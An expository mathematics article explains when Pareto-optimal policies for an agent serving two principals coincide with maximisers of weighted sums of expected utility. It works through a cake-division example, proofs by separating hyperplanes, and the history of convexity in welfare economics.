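# Pareto-optimal policies for two principals as maximisers of weighted sums of expected utility

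## Two principals, one policy and the pairs it can achieve

A policy is Pareto-optimal for two parties if no other available policy would serve one of them better without serving the other worse. The idea comes from economics and applies whenever one agent, such as a robot, a company, a trustee or a computer program, acts for two *principals*, the people or bodies whose interests it has to serve. The principals usually want different things, but the agent can follow only one policy, so somebody has to decide how much each principal's wishes count. A standard method is to multiply each principal's expected utility by a nonnegative weight and choose a policy that maximises the sum. The relationship between these weighted sums and Pareto optimality is a question in convex geometry, with consequences for statistics, welfare economics and the design of machines that serve more than one person.

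*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two nations considering whether to deploy a powerful AI system jointly, and a couple buying a domestic robot. In both cases, the parties must agree on what the machine will do when their wishes conflict. If they cannot, each may prefer to get its own machine. They bargain over the policy before the machine starts to act, and they would be foolish to choose one policy if another were better for both.

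### Policies and expected utility

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might have, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. If the agent may randomise, the rule can assign a probability distribution over actions instead. "Deliver the parcel to whichever principal answers the door first" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin to decide which principal gets the parcel". Because a policy covers every history in advance, the principals can compare two policies before anything has happened.

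For the comparison each principal needs a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the principal prefers. Each also needs beliefs, which assign a probability to every outcome given the policy. If a policy leads to outcomes x1, x2, …, xn with probabilities p1, p2, …, pn, its expected utility for a principal with utility function u is

EU = p1·u(x1) + p2·u(x2) + … + pn·u(xn).

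An outcome can be a whole course of events. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assign utility to the entire sequence of world states, and this utility need not be a sum of separate rewards collected along the way.

A person's utility numbers come from her preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four conditions on these preferences, and the conditions go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, she likes A at least as well as C (transitivity). In that case, some mixture of A and C is also exactly as good to her as B (continuity). Her ranking of two lotteries stays the same if both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery (independence).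 If she meets these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when she prefers the first.

The conditions determine that function except for its unit and zero point. Multiplying all its values by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change the ranking of lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with converting degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The theory does not relate Alice's unit to Bob's, so an expected utility of 20 for each does not mean that they are equally well off, and the sum of the two numbers depends on scales that somebody has to choose. Each principal's ranking of the policies stays the same under every such change of scale.

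### A cake to divide

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will decide who gets a cake. It can give Alice the whole cake, give each of them half, or give Bob the whole cake. Each cares only about their own share and values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

The first half of the cake is worth 20 to Alice and the second half only another 10. She is therefore indifferent between half a cake for certain and a lottery that gives her the whole cake with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 30 = 20. This remains true in other units, such as a scale where no cake counts 5, half a cake 205 and a whole cake 305. The lottery's expected utility is then 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 305 = 205, which is again the value of half a cake.

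Write the two expected utilities as a pair, Alice's first. The robot's three options yield the pairs (30,0), (20,20) and (0,30).

A robot that can randomise has many more policies than these. Critch supposes that the machine can generate and store a random number at the outset, and that this number affects the world only through the machine's actions. The machine can then pick policy A with probability p, or policy B with probability 1 − p, and follow its pick to the end. Such a policy is a *once-for-all mixture*. Before the draw, each outcome x has probability p·P(x given A) + (1 − p)·P(x given B). Multiply this by u(x), add up over all outcomes, and the total separates into two parts:

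EU(mixture) = p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(B).

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the equation holds for each principal whatever the utility function, as long as both accept p as the chance of the draw. The mixture's pair is then the weighted average of the pairs it mixes, with weights p and 1 − p. In problems with several steps, it matters that the draw happens only once. An agent that tossed a new coin at every step to choose between "always left" and "always right" would sometimes go left and then right, which neither policy ever does, and its expected utility need not be an average of theirs.

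For the cake, some mixtures come out as follows.

| What the robot does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Fair coin: whole cake to Alice, or half each | 25 | 10 |
| Fair coin: half each, or whole cake to Bob | 10 | 25 |
| Fair coin: whole cake to Alice, or whole cake to Bob | 15 | 15 |

More generally, let the robot give Alice everything with probability a, cut the cake with probability h and give Bob everything with probability b, where a + h + b = 1. The pair is (30a + 20h, 20h + 30b). Across all possible values of a, h and b, these pairs fill the triangle with corners (30,0), (20,20) and (0,30). Mixtures of two options lie on its edges, and mixtures of all three lie inside.

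No cleverer policy gets outside the triangle. The robot might let its decision depend on something that it observes, such as whether it is raining. But if Alice and Bob agree on the chance of rain, they also agree on the probabilities a, h and b that result, and the policy yields the same pair as a plain lottery with those probabilities. (The argument needs that agreement, and it breaks down in Critch and Russell's full version of the story, where the two principals disagree about the colour of the cake.)

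The triangle is the *achievable set* of this problem, the set of all expected-utility pairs that some allowed policy yields. It is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The achievable set is convex in every problem, because each point on the segment between two achievable pairs is a weighted average of them, and some once-for-all mixture of the policies behind those pairs yields it.

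### Dominance, and two kinds of Pareto optimality

One pair *dominates* another if it is at least as good for both principals and better for at least one. For example, (20,20) dominates (15,15), but neither of (25,10) and (10,25) dominates the other. A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no achievable pair dominates its own, and the pairs of all such policies make up the *frontier*. Changing the unit or zero point of Bob's utility does not affect dominance or Pareto-optimality, because dominance depends only on how each principal ranks the pairs.

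A policy is *weakly Pareto-optimal* if no achievable pair is strictly better for both principals. Every Pareto-optimal policy is weakly Pareto-optimal, because a pair that was strictly better for both would dominate it. But a weakly Pareto-optimal policy need not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose Bob is full after half a cake, so that half a cake and a whole one are both worth 20 to him. Giving him the whole cake yields (0,20), and cutting it in half yields (20,20), which is better for Alice and no worse for Bob. Giving Bob the whole cake is therefore not Pareto-optimal, but it is weakly Pareto-optimal because no policy gives him more than 20.

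Writers do not always distinguish the two conditions. Critch's formal definition of "Pareto optimal" is the weak one, which requires only that no alternative be strictly better for both principals. Later the same year, Critch and Russell used the term for the stronger condition, which requires that any alternative that is better for one principal be worse for another.

In the cake problem with its original values, the two notions agree, and the frontier consists of the two edges of the triangle that meet at (20,20). Let x be Alice's expected utility and y be Bob's. The edge from (30,0) to (20,20) lies on the line 2x + y = 60, so moving along it gives Bob 2 for every 1 that Alice gives up. The edge from (20,20) to (0,30) lies on the line x + 2y = 60, where Bob gains 1 for every 2 that Alice gives up. A pair that dominated a point on one of these edges would lie above that edge's line. No corner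 of the triangle lies above either line, so no point of the triangle does, and therefore no point of the triangle dominates a point on these edges.

The third edge, from (30,0) to (0,30), holds the policies that never cut the cake. Other achievable pairs dominate every point on it except its two ends. If a policy has some chance of giving Alice the whole cake and some chance of giving it to Bob, the robot can move a small probability q from each of these outcomes to cutting the cake. Alice then loses 30q from the first outcome and gains 20 × 2q = 40q from the extra halves, so she is better off by 10q, and so is Bob. An efficient robot may therefore randomise between cutting the cake and giving it all to Alice, or between cutting it and giving it all to Bob, but it never gives both of them a chance at the whole cake.

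### Can weights list the efficient policies?

The idea of Pareto efficiency predates its name. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, considered two people who contract over two quantities, such as the wages that Robinson Crusoe pays and the labour that Friday gives, and looked for the arrangements from which no small step would raise both utilities. These arrangements form a line, which he named the contract-curve, and he held that without arbitration the choice among its points is arbitrary. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, recounts that Vilfredo Pareto's first version, in 1894, added up different people's satisfactions after converting them into quantities of one good. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that one cannot add such unlike things, and in his 1906 manual Pareto instead defined the optimum as a position from which any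 small move benefits some people and harms others. In 2017, Critch asked what the criterion implies for a machine that two parties build together and that acts over many steps.

Dominance alone leaves the two principals with a great many efficient policies. In the cake problem one can draw them; in a problem with thousands of possible histories there is no picture to consult. Weighted sums suggest a way of listing them. Choose two nonnegative weights w1 and w2, not both zero and usually scaled to add up to 1, and let the agent maximise

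w1·(principal 1's expected utility) + w2·(principal 2's expected utility).

With equal weights, the robot's three options score 15, 20 and 15, so it cuts the cake. With weights of 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, they score 24, 20 and 6, so it gives Alice the whole cake. Each choice of weights turns the problem of two principals into an ordinary problem with one number to maximise. The question is whether maximising the weighted sum for every choice of weights finds all the efficient policies, and only those.

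This requires that every policy with the highest weighted sum be efficient, and also that every efficient policy have the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. The second requirement is less obvious. The robot that tosses a fair coin between giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it achieves the pair (25,10), which is on the frontier. But for any weights, its weighted sum is the average of the weighted sums of those two options, so it cannot exceed both. The policy can therefore have the highest weighted sum only if the two options tie.

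## Why every efficient pair maximises some weighted sum

The robot that tosses a coin between giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it has the highest weighted sum for one choice of weights, 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it both score 20, so the coin toss does too, while giving Bob the whole cake scores only 10. If the achievable set is convex, every weakly Pareto-optimal pair, and hence every Pareto-optimal one, maximises some weighted sum with nonnegative weights.

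For fixed weights, all expected-utility pairs (x,y) with the same weighted sum c lie on a straight line in the plane, w1·x + w2·y = c. Increasing c moves the line up or to the right without turning it. The best policies for these weights give pairs on the last such line that still touches the achievable set. This is a *supporting line*, meaning that it touches the set and the whole set lies on one side of it. To find weights for an efficient pair, we need a supporting line through that pair that does not slope upwards.

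### The proof

Let A be the achievable set and let (u1,u2) be a weakly Pareto-optimal pair in it.

Step 1. Let Q be the set of all pairs (x,y) with x > u1 and y > u2. This is the quadrant above and to the right of (u1,u2), without its edges. Every pair in Q is strictly better for both principals than (u1,u2). No achievable pair is strictly better for both, so A and Q have no point in common.

Step 2. Both sets are convex, and a line separates any two convex sets in the plane that have no point in common. Each set then lies on its own side of the line, though it may touch it. To prove this, let D be the set of all differences (q1 − a1, q2 − a2), where q = (q1,q2) is in Q and a = (a1,a2) is in A. D is convex, because a weighted average of differences is the difference of the weighted averages. It does not contain the origin (0,0), because A and Q share no point.

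Now consider the directions in which the points of D lie from the origin. D is all in one piece, so these directions fill an unbroken angle. No two of them are exactly opposite, since otherwise the segment between two points of D would pass through the origin, and convexity would put the origin in D. An unbroken angle of more than 180 degrees always contains two opposite directions. The angle is therefore at most 180 degrees, and some line through the origin has all of D on one side. In algebra, there are two numbers p1 and p2, not both zero, such that p1·(q1 − a1) + p2·(q2 − a2) is never negative. Rearranging gives

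p1·a1 + p2·a2 ≤ p1·q1 + p2·q2 for every a in A and every q in Q.

The pair (p1,p2) is the *normal* to the separating line, an arrow perpendicular to the line and pointing towards Q. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) uses the same set of differences to prove the theorem in any finite number of dimensions, where a hyperplane replaces the line.

Step 3 is to show that neither p1 nor p2 can be negative. The quadrant Q is unbounded to the right, so it contains the pair (u1 + t, u2 + 1) for every positive t. If p1 were negative, p1·(u1 + t) would fall without limit as t grows, and the right-hand side of the inequality would eventually drop below the left-hand side for any fixed achievable pair, contradicting the inequality. The same argument applies to p2, because Q is also unbounded upwards. Both numbers are therefore nonnegative, and dividing them by their sum gives weights w1 and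 w2 that add up to 1.

Step 4. For every positive number e, however small, Q contains the pair (u1 + e, u2 + e). The inequality then becomes

w1·a1 + w2·a2 ≤ w1·u1 + w2·u2 + e for every achievable pair (a1,a2).

Since e can be as small as one likes, no achievable pair has a higher weighted sum than (u1,u2), which completes the proof.

For the coin-tossing robot's pair (25,10), Q consists of the pairs with x > 25 and y > 10. The separating line is 2x + y = 60, which runs along the edge containing (25,10), and every pair in Q lies above it. The line's normal is (2,1), and scaling its components to sum to 1 gives the weights 2/3 and 1/3.

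Conversely, any pair that maximises a weighted sum with nonnegative weights, not both zero, is weakly Pareto-optimal, because a pair strictly better for both principals would have a higher weighted sum. This holds even if the set of pairs is not convex. For a convex set, the weakly Pareto-optimal pairs are therefore exactly those that maximise some such sum. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, credit this characterisation to the economist Menahem Yaari (1981). The match is not exact for full Pareto optimality, because a pair can maximise a sum that gives one principal zero weight even when another pair would make that principal better off without hurting the other.

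A policy may prescribe actions for millions of possible histories, but the proof uses only the expected utility it gives each principal. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point in the plane, with the two expected utilities as its coordinates.

### From number theory to welfare economics

The separating line comes from nineteenth-century number theory. Textbooks name Karl Hermann Brunn as the first mathematician to study convex sets systematically, but Kjeldsen (2007), in *From measuring tool to geometrical object*, finds that the modern theory grew mainly out of the work of Hermann Minkowski, who did not know Brunn's work when he started. Minkowski wanted to find the smallest value of expressions such as x² + xy + y² when x and y are whole numbers, not both zero. He turned this into a question about the shortest distance between points of a lattice. In an 1887 lecture he put a sphere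 around each lattice point and compared its volume with that of a cell of the lattice. Later he replaced the spheres with more general convex bodies.

Minkowski's theorem on supporting planes states that every boundary point of a convex body lies on a plane with the whole body on one side. Flåm and Greco write in *Tracing the Modern Concept of Convexity* that he announced it in section 8 of his *Geometrie der Zahlen* (1896) and proved it in section 16. His theorem on separating two convex bodies is in his collected works, published in 1911, two years after his death. Swetz, in *Mathematical Treasure*, dates the *Geometrie der Zahlen* to 1910, when the full book appeared, but adds that much of it had come out in 1896. Writers therefore date these results differently.

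Minkowski's proof of separation differs from the one in Step 2. As Soltan (2021) recounts in *Support and separation properties of convex sets in finite dimension*, Minkowski first took two bodies that do not touch and found the closest pair of points, one in each. A plane that crosses the segment between these points at right angles separates the bodies. For bodies that touch, he shrank one slightly, separated the two, and let the shrinking go to zero. He stated the result for three dimensions.

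Economists took up these methods about half a century later. Pareto had used differential calculus to describe an optimal state of the economy, and Debreu (1983), in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, traces this approach through to Oscar Lange (1942) and Maurice Allais (1943). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought convex sets into economics in their 1944 book on games. Border finds part of the algebra of the usual separation proof in that book, but thinks it is probably older.

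In the summer of 1950, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently applied convex sets to Pareto optimality. Arrow did so at a statistics symposium in Berkeley, and Debreu at a meeting of the Econometric Society at Harvard. The HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, lists both proofs under 1951, when the Berkeley proceedings appeared. Debreu considered the new treatment rigorous, and simpler and more general than the one using calculus.

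Arrow and Debreu derived a set of prices from the theorem. They worked in a space with one dimension for each good. Debreu takes a Pareto-optimal state of the economy and considers the set of all stocks of goods that could make every consumer at least as well off as in that state. The economy's actual stock lies on the boundary of this set. If the set is convex, a hyperplane supports it there, and the hyperplane's normal gives a price for each good. In the space of utilities, the same geometry gives a weight for each person. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, take the version with weights from Takashi Negishi (1960) and apply it to choosing a single treatment policy for two groups of people.

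### What the assumptions do

The proof uses the convexity of the achievable set only in Step 2, to obtain the separating line. If the upper-right edge of the set has a dent, an efficient pair in the dent may have no such line, and so may not maximise any weighted sum.

The set A need not be convex, as long as adding every pair that some achievable pair dominates makes it convex. Let A* be the enlarged set. If Q contained a pair from A*, it would also contain an achievable pair that is at least as good for both principals, which Step 1 rules out. So Q and A* have no pairs in common, and the remaining steps hold with A* in place of A. The added pairs change neither the frontier nor the highest weighted sum, since a pair that is no better for either principal cannot have a higher weighted sum when both weights are nonnegative. For this reason, Che and colleagues include dominated pairs in their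 definition of the possible utilities.

Suppose the robot cannot randomise but can cut the cake anywhere, and that a share s of the cake is worth 30√s to either principal, so the whole cake is worth 30. If Alice gets the share s and Bob gets the rest, their pair is (30√s, 30√(1 − s)), and all these pairs lie on a quarter of the circle x² + y² = 900. The arc alone is not convex, because it does not contain (15, 15), the point halfway between its ends, but the arc together with all the pairs it dominates is convex. Every way of dividing this cake therefore maximises some weighted sum, even without randomisation.

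The example works because the utility functions are concave, meaning that each further equal amount of cake adds less utility. A division halfway between two others therefore gives each principal at least the average of the utilities they would get from those two. Border presents a general theorem by Ky Fan, Irving Glicksberg and Alan Hoffman (1957). Given several concave functions on a convex set of choices, either some choice makes all of them positive, or there are nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which their weighted sum is never positive. Suppose the functions are the principals' gains in utility over a weakly Pareto-optimal division. No choice can make all the gains positive, so some weighted sum of them is never positive, which means that the division maximises the sum of the principals' utilities with those weights.

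The four steps do not require the achievable set to be closed (to contain its boundary) or bounded (to fit inside some circle), because the proof starts from a pair and finds weights for it. The two properties matter when one starts from the weights and looks for a policy that maximises the weighted sum. A weighted sum is continuous, so it reaches a maximum on every nonempty, closed and bounded set in the plane. If either property fails, there may be no best policy.

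Suppose a rule requires the robot to cut the cake with probability h below 1. The achievable set is now the cake triangle without the corner (20,20). It is still convex and bounded, but no longer closed. With equal weights, a policy scores 15 + 5h, which can get arbitrarily close to 20 but never reach it, so every policy scores lower than some other policy.

A set can also be closed and still have no maximiser. Turning one of Border's examples upside down gives the set of all pairs with x > 0 and y ≤ −1/x, which is convex and closed but unbounded. Moving along its edge through (1,−1), (2,−1/2), (3,−1/3) and so on makes both principals better off at every step. If principal 2 has all the weight, the weighted sum approaches 0 but never reaches it. If principal 1 has any weight, the sum grows without limit. No choice of weights has a maximiser, but the theorem still holds because the set has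 no weakly Pareto-optimal pair.

If the achievable set is closed and bounded, every inefficient pair is also dominated by some efficient pair. Among the achievable pairs that are at least as good for both principals as the inefficient one, one has the highest total x + y. No achievable pair can dominate it, because a dominating pair would also be at least as good for both principals as the inefficient one and would have a higher total. The full cake triangle is closed and bounded, and so is the achievable set of any problem in which the robot mixes a finite number of policies.

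### From weights to corners and edges

In the cake triangle, the best policy depends on the weights. If Alice's weight is w1 and Bob's is 1 − w1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30·w1, cutting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30·(1 − w1).

| Alice's weight | Best policy | Expected-utility pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | (0,30) |
| Exactly 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob, half each, or any mixture of these | The edge from (0,30) to (20,20) |
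| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | (20,20) |
| Exactly 2/3 | Half each, whole cake to Alice, or any mixture of these | The edge from (20,20) to (30,0) |
| Above 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | (30,0) |

As w1 rises from 0 to 1, the supporting line turns from horizontal to vertical. While the line pivots on a corner of the triangle, the best policy does not change. When it lies along an edge, all the policies on that edge tie, and a slight further turn leaves it touching only the next corner.

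Any polygon behaves in the same way. Take an edge of the frontier that runs from (a,b) to (c,d), where c is greater than a and b is greater than d. Its two ends tie if w1·(c − a) = w2·(b − d), that is, if

w1/w2 = (b − d)/(c − a).

All points on the edge from (20,20) to (30,0) have the same weighted sum when the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's is 20/10 = 2. Each edge has one such ratio. A vertex between two edges is the only maximiser for every ratio strictly between theirs. At an edge's own ratio, all its points tie, so a point inside an edge is never the only maximiser. If the frontier has five vertices, it has four edges, and all but four ratios lead to a single vertex.

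A whole frontier can be one straight edge, as in the simplest example in Viviano and Bradic. A policymaker can treat only a limited share of a population made up of two groups, and a rule sets the fraction of each group to treat. Suppose the groups are equally large, there is enough treatment for half of all people, and treatment is worth 0.4 to each person in the first group and 0.2 to each person in the second. A group's welfare is its average gain. An efficient rule uses all the treatment, so the frontier runs straight from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.2). With weights of 1/3 on the first group and 2/3 on the second, all efficient rules tie. With any other weights, the best rule treats everybody in one group and nobody in the other.

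Viviano and Bradic want the policymaker to choose the fairest of the efficient rules. If the fairest rule is the one that makes the two groups' welfare differ least, it treats a third of the first group and two thirds of the second, and each group's welfare is about 0.133. This rule maximises the weighted sum only at the weights where every other efficient rule does too.

On a smooth curve there are no such ties. In the example where the robot can cut the cake anywhere, Alice gets 64 per cent of the cake at the point (24,18) on the circle. The only line that supports the set there is the tangent, which is at right angles to the radius. Its normal is (24,18), so the only weights for this point are 4/7 for Alice and 3/7 for Bob. Each choice of weights also has exactly one best division, in which Alice's share is w1²/(w1² + w2²), so a small change in the weights moves the cut only a little.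 In the original cake problem, raising Alice's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, but if it rises from 0.66 to 0.67, Bob loses his half of the cake.

A frontier can combine corners, straight edges and smooth stretches. Minkowski classified the boundary points of a convex body by the normals of their supporting planes, and Flåm and Greco report that a point is a corner in his sense if these normals fill a cone with an interior. In the plane, a corner of the frontier therefore maximises the weighted sum for a whole interval of weights. There can be infinitely many corners, but one can always number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, because their intervals overlap at most at the ends, so each contains a fraction that lies in no other.

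Whatever the shape of the frontier, giving a principal more weight never makes that principal worse off. Let (x,y) be a best pair when principal 1 has weight w, and let (x′,y′) be a best pair when principal 1 has a higher weight w′. Each pair scores at least as much as the other at its own weights:

w·x + (1 − w)·y ≥ w·x′ + (1 − w)·y′

w′·x′ + (1 − w′)·y′ ≥ w′·x + (1 − w′)·y

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by w′ − w gives x′ − x ≥ y′ − y. If x′ were smaller than x, then y′ would also be smaller than y. The second pair would be worse for both principals, so it could not be best at any weights.

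## Zero weights, positive weights and the exact statement

Suppose the robot can also give Alice the whole cake and Bob a biscuit, which is worth 5 to him and nothing to her. This option yields (30,5), while giving Alice the cake and Bob nothing yields (30,0). With a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, both options score 30, the highest weighted sum available, yet (30,5) dominates (30,0).

By the separating-line proof, every Pareto-optimal pair in a convex set maximises a weighted sum with nonnegative weights. The converse can fail when a principal has zero weight, so the two conditions are not equivalent.

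Both halves hold for weak Pareto optimality. The achievable set now has a vertical edge from (30,0) to (30,5). Every pair on this edge is weakly Pareto-optimal, but only (30,5) is Pareto-optimal.

### What positive weights guarantee, and what they miss

If both weights are positive, every maximiser is Pareto-optimal. A pair that dominated it would be at least as good for both principals and better for one, and that principal's positive weight would make the sum higher. This holds even if the set is not convex, and even if one weight is tiny. With weights of 0.99 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, the option with the biscuit scores 29.75 and the one without it scores 29.7.

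If only one pair maximises the sum, that pair is Pareto-optimal even when one weight is zero, because any pair that dominated it would also maximise the sum. But Weidner (2017) points out in *Proper Efficiency and Cone Efficiency* that uniqueness is difficult to check. It is guaranteed if the achievable set is strictly convex, meaning that the segment between any two of its points runs through the interior. Che and colleagues note that when such a set is also closed, the Pareto-optimal pairs are exactly the maximisers for nonnegative weights. This result is well known, but they could not find out who first observed it.

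If only positive weights are allowed, some Pareto-optimal pairs no longer maximise any weighted sum. Consider the quarter disc of all pairs with x and y nonnegative and x² + y² at most 1. Its arc is the frontier of the robot that can cut the cake anywhere, with all utilities divided by 30. The end point (1,0), where Alice gets the whole cake, is Pareto-optimal because no other pair in the disc gives her as much as 1. Its weighted sum is w1, but the highest weighted sum on the disc is √(w1² + w2²), which exceeds w1 whenever w2 is positive. The point therefore maximises the weighted sum only when the weights are (1,0).

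The reason is that Bob gains far more from his first crumb than Alice loses by giving it up. With weights of 0.99 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob, the best division gives Bob about 0.01% of the cake. On the original scale, Alice loses about 0.0015 and Bob gains about 0.3. Reducing Bob's weight shrinks his share, but he still gets some cake as long as his weight is positive.

With two principals, positive weights miss at most two efficient pairs. If an efficient pair has no positive weights, one principal must have all the weight, and the pair must be as good as possible for that principal. Among all the pairs that are best for principal 1, only one is efficient, the one that gives principal 2 the most. The pairs that positive weights miss can therefore only be the two ends of the frontier. (With three principals, they can miss a whole line of efficient points.)

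Both problems can occur at the same pair. In an example from Che and colleagues, Alice and Bob share one unit of each of two goods, here called cake and tea. Alice's utility is her share of the cake. Bob's is the square root of his share of the cake plus his share of the tea. If Alice has all the weight, she gets the whole cake, and the division of the tea does not affect the sum. Bob's utility can then be anything from 0 to 1, and only the pair (1,1) is efficient. No positive weight for Bob supports that pair, because giving him a small enough share s of the cake lowers Alice's utility by s and raises his by √s, which is many times larger. The only weights that support (1,1) are therefore (1,0), and under those weights it ties with pairs that it dominates.

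The tie depends on Alice's indifference to tea. Che and colleagues prove that if everybody has a concave utility function and always wants more of every good, every maximiser of a weighted sum with nonnegative weights is Pareto-optimal. Moving goods from a person with zero weight to one with positive weight would raise the sum, so at a maximum the people with zero weight have nothing that anyone else could use.

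### On a polytope, positive weights miss nothing

Neither difficulty arises at the ends of the frontier in the original cake problem. Giving Alice the whole cake is the best policy whenever her weight is above 2/3, so it maximises many sums in which Bob's weight is positive. More generally, if the set of achievable expected-utility pairs is a polytope, every Pareto-optimal pair maximises a weighted sum with both weights positive.

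To prove it, let A be a polygon and (u1,u2) a Pareto-optimal pair in it. We already know that the pair maximises a sum with nonnegative weights. If both weights are positive, the proof is done. Otherwise one principal, say principal 1, has all the weight, so no pair in A gives principal 1 more than u1.

Now look at the vertices (a,b) that are better for principal 2, those with b > u2. If there are none, (u1,u2) is best for both principals and maximises every sum with positive weights. If there are some, each of them must have a < u1, since otherwise it would dominate (u1,u2). For each one, compute principal 1's loss per unit of principal 2's gain:

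(u1 − a)/(b − u2).

These ratios are all positive, and because a polygon has finitely many vertices, there is a smallest ratio, r. We give principal 1 a weight of 1 and principal 2 a weight of r. Moving from (u1,u2) to a vertex with b > u2 changes the weighted sum by r·(b − u2) − (u1 − a), which is at most zero by the choice of r. A vertex with b ≤ u2 is no better for either principal, so its weighted sum cannot be higher. Every other pair in the polygon is a weighted average of vertices, so its weighted sum cannot be higher either.

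For (30,5) in the biscuit problem, the vertices that are better for Bob are (20,20) and (0,30). Moving to (20,20) lowers Alice's expected utility by 10 and raises Bob's by 15, a ratio of 2/3. Moving to (0,30) lowers hers by 30 and raises his by 25, a ratio of 6/5. So r is 2/3, and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 3/5 for Alice and 2/5 for Bob.

On the quarter disc, the proof fails at the choice of r. If the policy moves from (1,0) to (0.8,0.6), principal 1 loses a third as much as principal 2 gains. If it moves from (1,0) to (0.98,0.199), principal 1 loses about a tenth as much as principal 2 gains, and shorter moves make this ratio smaller still. The ratios come arbitrarily close to zero, and none of them is the smallest.

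The result holds for any finite number of principals. The directions that lead from an efficient point of a polytope into the polytope form a finitely generated cone, which is closed. Because the point is efficient, the cone contains no nonzero direction in which nobody loses, so it is disjoint from the set of nonnegative vectors whose components add up to 1. That set is closed and bounded, so a hyperplane strictly separates it from the cone. The hyperplane's normal has a positive dot product with every vector in the set, including (1,0,…,0) and the other unit vectors, so all its components are positive. Its dot product with any direction in the cone is at most zero, so the efficient point maximises the weighted sum that has these components as weights.

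Economists associate this result with Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1951 studied production from a finite list of activities and found positive prices for its efficient points. Che and colleagues extend it to some problems with infinitely many choices. If the choices form a polyhedron and each utility function is concave and made of finitely many linear pieces, the achievable set together with all the pairs it dominates is also a polyhedron. The result therefore holds for a cake that the robot can cut anywhere, provided that the utility functions have this form rather than curving smoothly.

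*Supplement to “Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every efficient pair in a closed convex set to maximise a weighted sum with positive weights. The condition applies to the achievable set enlarged to include all the pairs it dominates. Each efficient pair must belong, for some choice of weights, to a set of maximisers over this enlarged set that contains only efficient pairs. The quarter disc fails the condition because of the enlargement. With weights (1,0), the point (1,0) is the only maximiser on the disc itself, but on the enlarged set it ties with (1,−1) and every other point directly below it.

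### Efficient pairs as limits

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that on a closed and bounded convex set, the maximisers for positive weights are dense in the frontier, meaning that every efficient point has such maximisers arbitrarily close to it. On the quarter disc, the weights (1,1/n) select a point on the arc for each n, and these points converge to (1,0) as n grows. Weidner credits V. V. Podinovskij and V. D. Nogin with a proof that does not need the set to be bounded.

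Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, sketch a proof that loosens the definition of dominance. For two principals, one pair also counts as better than another if one principal gains and the other loses at most a small fraction d of that gain. Starting from an efficient pair u, they choose an achievable pair that is at least as good as u in this wider sense and that no achievable pair beats in that sense. A supporting line through the chosen pair must have positive weights for both principals, because if either weight were zero, the wider rule would accept changes that lower the weighted sum. As d shrinks to zero, the achievable pairs that are at least as good as u in the wider sense close in on u, since nothing dominates u, so the chosen pairs converge to u.

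This gives a chain in which each set contains the one before it:

maximisers for positive weights ⊂ Pareto-optimal pairs ⊂ limits of maximisers for positive weights ⊂ maximisers for nonnegative weights.

The quarter disc shows that the first two sets can differ. The biscuit example shows that the last two can also differ, since (30,0) maximises a sum with nonnegative weights but is not a limit of maximisers for positive weights. Whether the middle two sets can differ depends on the number of principals.

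With two principals, any limit of maximisers for positive weights is efficient. Che and colleagues prove this as follows. Let a sequence of maximisers for positive weights, scaled to add up to 1, converge to a utility pair u in the closed achievable set. Some subsequence of the weights converges, and u maximises the weighted sum for the limiting weights. If both limiting weights are positive, u is efficient. Otherwise one principal, say principal 1, has all the weight in the limit, so no achievable pair gives principal 1 more than u does. If some achievable pair v dominated u, it would therefore be equally good for principal 1 and strictly better for principal 2. Each pair in the sequence is efficient and gives principal 1 no more than v does, so it must give principal 2 at least as much as v does. Since v gives principal 2 strictly more than u does, the sequence could not converge to u.

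With three principals, the argument fails, as Che and colleagues show with a "tilted cone" adapted from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell and from later work by Gabriel Bitran and Thomas Magnanti. The cone's base is the slice of the unit disc between the points K = (0,1,0) and, for example, S = (0.6,0.8,0), where principal 3 gets nothing. Its apex is V = (0,1,1), and the cone includes all mixtures of the base and the apex.

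The point (0.28,0.96,0) lies on the arc between K and S. With weights of 0.28, 0.96 and 0.02 it scores 1, while V scores 0.98 and no point of the disc scores more than 1, so (0.28,0.96,0) is efficient. Any other point (a,b,0) on the arc, except K, also maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, which can be a, b and any positive number below 1 − b. These points converge to K as a approaches 0. But K is not efficient, because V gives principal 2 the same utility and principal 3 more. V does not dominate the other points on the arc because they give principal 1 positive utility, while V and K both give principal 1 zero.

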